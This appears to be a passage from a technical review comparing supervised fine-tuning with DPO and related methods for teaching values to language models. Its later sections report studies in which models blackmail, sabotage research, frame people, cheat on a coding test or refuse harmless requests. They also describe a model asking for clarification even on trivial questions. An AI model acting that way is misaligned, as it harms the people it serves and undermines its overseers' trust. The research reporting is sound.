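| 7 billion parameters | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |

SFT and ORPO were also close on most of the other eight tests, and neither was consistently ahead. DPO usually did much worse than both. With the smaller model, however, DPO scored higher than SFT on all three sets of Python gaps, but those sets have only 409 gaps in total.

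DPO's completions ran past the end of the gap, which Erfanian and colleagues think is why it failed, but this explains little of the result on Delulu. When they cut each completion to the correct number of lines, DPO's scores rose only to 16.9% and 25.8%, so most of its completions were wrong for some other reason.

Likelihood displacement seems a better explanation, since the chosen and rejected code often differed in a single name and the network probably represented them similarly. ORPO, whose SFT term counteracts displacement, did well on the same pairs. But this explanation is a guess, because Erfanian and colleagues don't report log-probabilities.

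Poor settings could also be the cause. The paper lists neither a β nor a learning rate for DPO. It reports only four completed runs with DPO or ORPO, one for each method and model size, so Erfanian and colleagues apparently didn't search for better settings. By comparison, Aakanksha and colleagues tried several settings for DPO and chose a learning rate 600 times smaller than the one they used for SFT. If Erfanian and colleagues used the same learning rate for DPO as for SFT, it was 100 times higher than the DPO rate Aakanksha and colleagues chose.

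The paper attributes SFT's success partly to the selection of difficult examples. A panel of language models rated how convincing each error was, and in a separate test, examples with convincing errors taught the model more. However, these ratings weren't used to select the data for the main SFT run. That run also used no rejected answers, so the model just learned from real code. DPO used the same chosen answers and still failed, so good chosen answers aren't enough to make DPO work.

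In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap in the same direction. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to express particular emotions, such as joy or anger, and asked GPT-4o to identify the emotion in its open-ended answers. GPT-4o recognized the intended emotion 73.5% of the time after SFT and 57.8% after DPO. After SFT, the model also did better on multiple-choice questions about its emotional state (46.7% against 34.0%), and its answers were slightly more fluent.

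The two methods were trained on different data, which may well have affected the comparison. The SFT model trained for 2,048 steps on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, and the DPO model trained for 128 steps on user-written texts with emotion labels. DPO's shorter training probably did not put it at a disadvantage, since these runs were among the best from a wide search, and further DPO training had unpredictable effects and made the text worse.

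A prompt telling the model which emotion to express, without further training, scored 74.6%, about the same as SFT. Adding examples and a request for strong emotion raised this to 87.3%. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered personality instead of emotion, both SFT and DPO did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but much worse on open-ended answers to everyday situations.

### What a fair comparison requires

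To test whether one loss is better than another, a study should change only the loss.

Both methods should train on the same prompts and chosen answers, with the same number of passes. However, 1,000 contrastive pairs contain 2,000 answers, and SFT uses only half of them. Giving both methods the same pairs is fair if annotation is the main constraint, but if computing time is, SFT should get more passes or more examples.

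The best learning rate for SFT can ruin a model trained with DPO, so each method needs its own search, with a similar number of attempts. DPO also has an extra setting, β, which makes it easier to accidentally tune one method more than the other.

If DPO starts from an SFT model, the baseline should be that same model after a comparable amount of further SFT. Otherwise, improvements that come only from longer training may be attributed to DPO.

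If one model's prompts include preference descriptors, which specify the side to take, the other model's prompts should include them too. The untrained model should also get them, since the results on emotions suggest that an instruction alone can match fine-tuning.

The table applies the first three conditions to the comparisons between SFT and DPO alone.

| Study | Same examples | Equal tuning | Same starting model |
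|---|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Yes | More for DPO | Yes |
| Feng and Yang | Yes | More for DPO, but only for use after SFT | Yes |
| Erfanian and colleagues | Yes | Apparently no search for DPO | Apparently |
| Pant | No, SFT had twice as many passes | No search described | Yes |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | No, different datasets | Wide search for both | Yes |

None of the studies meets all three conditions. Feng and Yang come closest, but their task makes the two losses almost identical. Aakanksha and colleagues are probably the best source on realistic answers. Their extra tuning favored DPO, which makes DPO's poor result without SFT more convincing.

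Longer training probably doesn't explain the small gains from adding DPO in these two studies. Feng and Yang's SFT model reached its best accuracy in the ninth of ten passes, and Aakanksha and colleagues ran SFT until it converged. Longer training could explain the gain in Pant's study, where SFT stopped after two passes and the combined model then had a third.

Using LoRA for only one method could matter even more. In Feng and Yang's experiments, replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for SFT and 1.6 points for DPO. The differences between SFT and DPO were all smaller.

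The condition on descriptors matters when the data contains opposite preferences. Wang and colleagues' comparison of PFT with SFT used such data and almost certainly met the condition.

### Little of the data contains a value conflict

Even in a fair comparison, a win over SFT on these benchmarks would not show that contradictory values caused SFT's weakness. The code completion and paraphrase data have a correct answer for every example. The emotion experiments train on one emotion at a time, which is single-value SFT. Most of the multilingual pairs came from UltraFeedback, where the value gap is usually small. If contradictions caused SFT's weakness, its disadvantage should grow as the examples disagree more, but none of these studies varied the amount of disagreement.

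The multilingual study comes close to a real conflict. Its annotator guidelines gave a question about the best way to consume marijuana as an example of local harm, since many countries allow the drug. People in two countries could reasonably want opposite answers. However, GPT-4 labelled the pairs in every language, so the training data could reflect a disagreement between cultures only if GPT-4 applied different standards in different languages.

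HH-RLHF is the other partial exception, because it combines pairs that annotators judged for helpfulness with pairs they judged for harmlessness. In Pant's results, adding DPO to SFT made the model more helpful and slightly less harmless, as one might expect if DPO had favored helpfulness over harmlessness. But the loss of harmlessness amounts to two prompts out of 50, and Pant also found many pairs in which neither answer was clearly less harmful.

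If a benchmark did contain a value conflict, a win rate could be misleading. Suppose that an SFT model gives cautious advice about the start-up 70% of the time and bold advice the rest of the time, that a DPO model always gives cautious advice, and that 70% of the judges prefer caution. When both models advise caution, each wins half of the comparisons. When the SFT model gives bold advice, the DPO model wins 70% of them. The DPO model's overall win rate is 56% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7), and it would be 65% with a single judge who always preferred caution. The DPO model would therefore beat the SFT model only because it never gives the advice that the minority prefers, even though its cautious answers are no better.

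## Observations of real training data and production models

The benchmark studies mostly used data in which values rarely clash, so they don't show how often developers face contradictory examples in practice. Some preference datasets contain several judgements of the same two answers, so researchers can count the disagreements.

### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examines two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators favored different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side thought their preferred answer was significantly better.

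These percentages depend on the number of annotators, because a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. If every comparison had the same split and there were no ties, an 88/12 split would make four annotators disagree on 40% of comparisons. Two annotators would then disagree on 21%, slightly less than the 27% for InstructGPT's contractors. By this rough estimate, the average comparison is less contested than the start-up question, which split 70/30.

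The researchers also examined a sample of disagreements to look for their causes. The last column of the table assigns each cause to one of the four sources of contradiction, though some causes could fit more than one. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Source of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | People disagree |
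| Format | 20% | 32% | People disagree |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | People disagree |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Missing context |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Missing context |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Clashing principles |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Wrong labels, at least partly |

Most of these disagreements are about style. Refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16% of the disagreements in MultiPref, or about 6% of all its pairs. This fits the small value gap that Bhatia and colleagues found in other preference datasets.

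Developers often remove contradictions before training. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, and combining several judgements into one by majority vote is standard. For the start-up question, a majority vote would turn a 70–30 split into a single label for caution. SFT on the chosen response would then teach the model to always give cautious advice, as would DPO. SFT preserves the minority view only if the developer keeps the individual votes.

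Keeping contradictory judgements in the training data may not be enough to teach a reward model which pairs of answers are contested. *Diverging Preferences* tested one model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two answers were 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. Reward models trained on every individual judgement also failed to separate contested pairs from uncontested ones. In theory, contradictory votes should shrink the gap between scores, but for new answers the model must first predict from the text that people would disagree.

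### Conflicts among written principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles for chatbots conflict. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and asked GPT-4o which of two answers each principle favored. The answers came from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different answers. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful answer to a medical question, while "See a doctor" fits the principle of referring people to experts. Annotators had no fixed order of priority. In HH-RLHF they tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty above being helpful and protecting free speech, but no principle always took priority.

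In other pairs, at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other. Human labels went against this consensus 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14% to 20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. These rates are high, given that coin flips would go against it 50% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that the annotators misread or ignored the principles, but the labels would count as wrong in either case.

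The true error rate may be lower, for three reasons. The annotators weren't working from this list, so they may have had good reasons that it doesn't cover. A single principle out of 21 is also enough for a consensus if the others are neutral. Finally, the verdict on each principle came from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o labelled the HH-RLHF pairs, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3, so some of the apparent human errors are probably cases where other capable judges would disagree with GPT-4o.

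Buyl and colleagues also trained two reward models on the HH-RLHF labels, which went against the consensus about 22% of the time. They report that reinforcement learning then failed to pass the annotators' priorities on to the language models. But they tested the language models by having them choose between two answers, and Llama-3 8B went against the consensus about two thirds of the time both before and after training. A model that does worse than chance probably can't do the test properly, so this result is weak evidence of how it would write its own answers.

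Contradictory training signals can also come from a developer's own rules. Companies publish long specifications of how their models should behave, and language models often use these documents to label training data. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

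Researchers collected answers from 12 models and rated how strongly each answer favored each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Some of this divergence only reflects companies' different aims, so the more relevant test involves five OpenAI models that share one published specification. Three language models judged whether the answers complied with it. In 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, a majority of the judges found that all five models' answers did not comply. This rose to 5.1% among scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

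Zhang and colleagues take such cases as a sign of problems in the specification, and when they read examples, they found principles that contradict each other. But the failures could also come from training that didn't teach the rules well. The percentages don't show how often principles conflict in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to contain a conflict.

The disagreement between the judges may matter more for training. Any two of them agreed on only about 70% of the answers, although they all had the same document. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when judged by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough. If a developer used several such models to label training data, the labels would contradict each other even where the developer intended only one rule.

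### Can SFT learn a disagreement?

In theory, SFT reproduces the proportions of conflicting answers in its training data. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this deliberately in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including opinion surveys, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a task description followed by answers from the same source, in random order.

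The loss is the same cross-entropy as in SFT and applies only to the answers. The model has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching the distribution of possible answers. It can also use earlier answers to predict later ones, for example by inferring what a particular person thinks. The model trains on the data only once, which makes individual answers harder to memorize.

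Sorensen and colleagues trained three pretrained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from other sources. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far each model's probabilities were from the true proportions. A model that always gave the majority answer to a question with a 70/30 split would score 0.12 or 0.17, depending on the base of the logarithm. The table shows averages over models and datasets.

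| Model | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 |
| The developer's chat version | 0.228 |
| Pretrained, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |
| The same, but with loss only on the first answer | 0.067 |
| Pretrained, then 3,900 examples of tasks that test knowledge or skill | 0.111 |
| Pretrained, then 3,900 examples from Spectrum Tuning | 0.086 |
| Chat version, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |

The version with loss only on the first answer is very close to ordinary SFT, and it matched the proportions as well as the full method. The two runs with 3,900 examples used the same loss, but training on knowledge and skills moved the model further from the true proportions. This is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to reflect a disagreement, provided that the examples contain one.

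The last row is perhaps the most surprising. The chat versions had lost much of the spread during their developers' full training, but Spectrum Tuning restored it, so the lost views hadn't disappeared from the model for good. The comparison doesn't show which stage of training removed the spread, because the chat versions had been through both SFT and later stages.

Most of the ability to match proportions comes from pretraining. Against the pretrained models, Spectrum Tuning did better in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. On a dataset of opinions about political questions, the two were almost the same. (The paper says that chat versions did worse than pretrained models on every task, but Llama's chat version did better at simulating draws from an urn.)

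The method also helped slightly with unstated preferences. In one test, models predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers. The models trained with Spectrum Tuning were right 42% to 44% of the time, two to four percentage points more than the chat versions. But they were worse at general tasks and often ignored instructions such as a word limit. A developer who wanted both a good assistant and a faithful spread of opinions would still have to find a way to combine them.

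### Gemini after SFT alone

Bhatia and colleagues concluded from small models that SFT sets most of a model's values. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar result for two large commercial models. The company's interpretability team applied Gemini's SFT mixture to the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones.

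One group of tests measured whether the models broke constraints to reach a performance target, how often they made the wrong decision in an ethical dilemma, and how often they noticed that they were being tested. Other tests counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. In a programming task, the models had to speed up an algorithm, and a language model checked whether they had cheated. The team also used language models to look for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users, though many of the cases they flagged were probably false positives.

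The models with only SFT scored much like the released ones across the tests. Google DeepMind had not expected this and concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of the properties tested, while later stages such as reinforcement learning contribute little. The team warns that the conclusion may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

The experiment doesn't fully support the title. As one reader pointed out, the comparison doesn't include the pretrained models before SFT, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Another reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective. In that case, similar scores would reflect how Google trained Gemini, not a general limit on what later training stages can do.

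The SFT answers may also carry over the effects of earlier reinforcement learning. Developers often have an existing model, known as a teacher, write the answers for SFT. If reinforcement learning has changed how the teacher behaves, a new model can pick up that behaviour by imitation. So even when SFT has a large effect on the new model's behaviour, a preference method may have originally produced that behaviour in the teacher.

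The results provide a little evidence about majority rule. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of attempts after SFT. If the next stage strongly exaggerated the majority, the released model would almost never cheat, and the scores would differ a lot. The scores didn't differ that much, so large-scale exaggeration probably didn't happen for the behaviours tested. But an average of 30% could also mean that the model always cheats on some tasks and never on others, in which case no task would have a minority behaviour to suppress.

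Google hasn't published Gemini's SFT mixture, so outsiders can't tell how many of its examples contradict each other, or whether the developers made the data consistent before training. The team also didn't vary the amount of contradiction to see whether the scores changed.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

In a follow-up from June 2026, Google DeepMind reports that deleting examples of a bad habit from the SFT data works surprisingly poorly as a way to prevent it. The team studied three habits of Gemini after SFT: expressing distress when a user keeps saying it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

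They considered seven explanations:

- The filter misses mild examples of the habit.
- Answers from a closely related model pass on its habits even when their content has nothing to do with them.
- The model learned a "Gemini" character in pretraining, and SFT activates it.
- The remaining SFT answers fit a character that has the habit.
- The SFT prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining.
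- Some prompts cause the habit whatever the answers are.
- Pretraining fixes the habit, and no SFT data can remove it.

To narrow down the causes, the team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and varied only the source of the answers. The model still doubted the date and blackmailed when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It largely did neither when they were Olmo's original answers or came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Since the prompts and the pretrained model stayed the same, the answers must be the main cause of both habits. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on the source of the answers.

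The team then mixed the two sets, choosing Gemini's or Olmo's answer at random for each prompt. Doubts about the date increased smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which resembles the theoretical result that SFT copies the frequencies in its training data. Blackmail appeared at a lower share of Gemini answers and varied more between runs. None of the other developers came closer to varying the amount of contradiction. But each prompt still had only one answer, and the two sources differed in a habit rather than in a considered view about values.

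A further test compared deleting prompts with replacing their answers. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Similarly, replacing the answers to the 540 prompts that involved role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail increased when Gemini's answers replaced Olmo's on just 89 prompts that at least one of the two models had refused.

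The one-logit model helps explain the difference. Deleting the 30 bold answers about the start-up works perfectly because the cautious ones answer the same question. But if a developer deletes every example about start-ups, the model must generalize from what else it has learned about risk. Deleting an answer only stops it from reinforcing the habit, while replacing it also trains the model against the habit. This suggests that a developer with contradictory data who has settled on one view should rewrite the opposing answers instead of removing them.

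The results are preliminary. The lack of blackmail from Olmo after SFT may only mean that it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity. The team also hasn't run the replacement test on Gemini's own SFT prompts, where the habits first appeared.

### Synthetic data for values

Developers can also write new SFT data to teach the values they want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

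| Additional SFT data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but almost three times as much | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

Every example in the second row shows the right choice in a situation much like the test, so the examples hardly contradict each other, yet the model improved only modestly. The better answers were trained with the same loss and made the same choices, but they also explained them. When SFT does badly on values, the cause may therefore be examples that don't explain their choices rather than examples that contradict each other.

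The advice data was also efficient, with 3 million tokens compared with 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas. The key step was the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the gain to better answers. Rewriting every answer to fit the same document presumably also made the answers more consistent with each other, but the researchers didn't measure consistency.

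They present these methods as a supplement to reinforcement learning. In a test with smaller models, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution and on high-quality SFT data persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. They note that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that other companies might get different results.

What a model learns from SFT also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification in those documents. The fine-tuning examples must therefore have been compatible with more than one set of values.

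Google DeepMind adapted both approaches for Gemini 3 Flash, and its *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a problem with one-sided data. To teach the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests, the team wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was sensible, but the model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". It also needed examples of clear questions with direct answers. These teach the model when to ask for clarification, though they may look contradictory to someone who only counts how often the assistant asks.

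Filtering had a limited effect here too. The team removed the examples that opened with emotional validation, which made up more than 20% of the data. The trained model still opened this way 20% of the time, compared with 26% before filtering.

The same project also compared SFT with a paired objective. For each prompt, the chosen answer came from a model instructed to show the desired trait, and the rejected answer came from a model without that instruction. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers less likely without making the chosen ones more likely, so the team switched to BDPO, a bounded variant. BDPO sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable. Google DeepMind decided it wasn't worth using over SFT. The chosen answer was always the one with the trait, so this comparison doesn't show which method would work better with contradictory labels.
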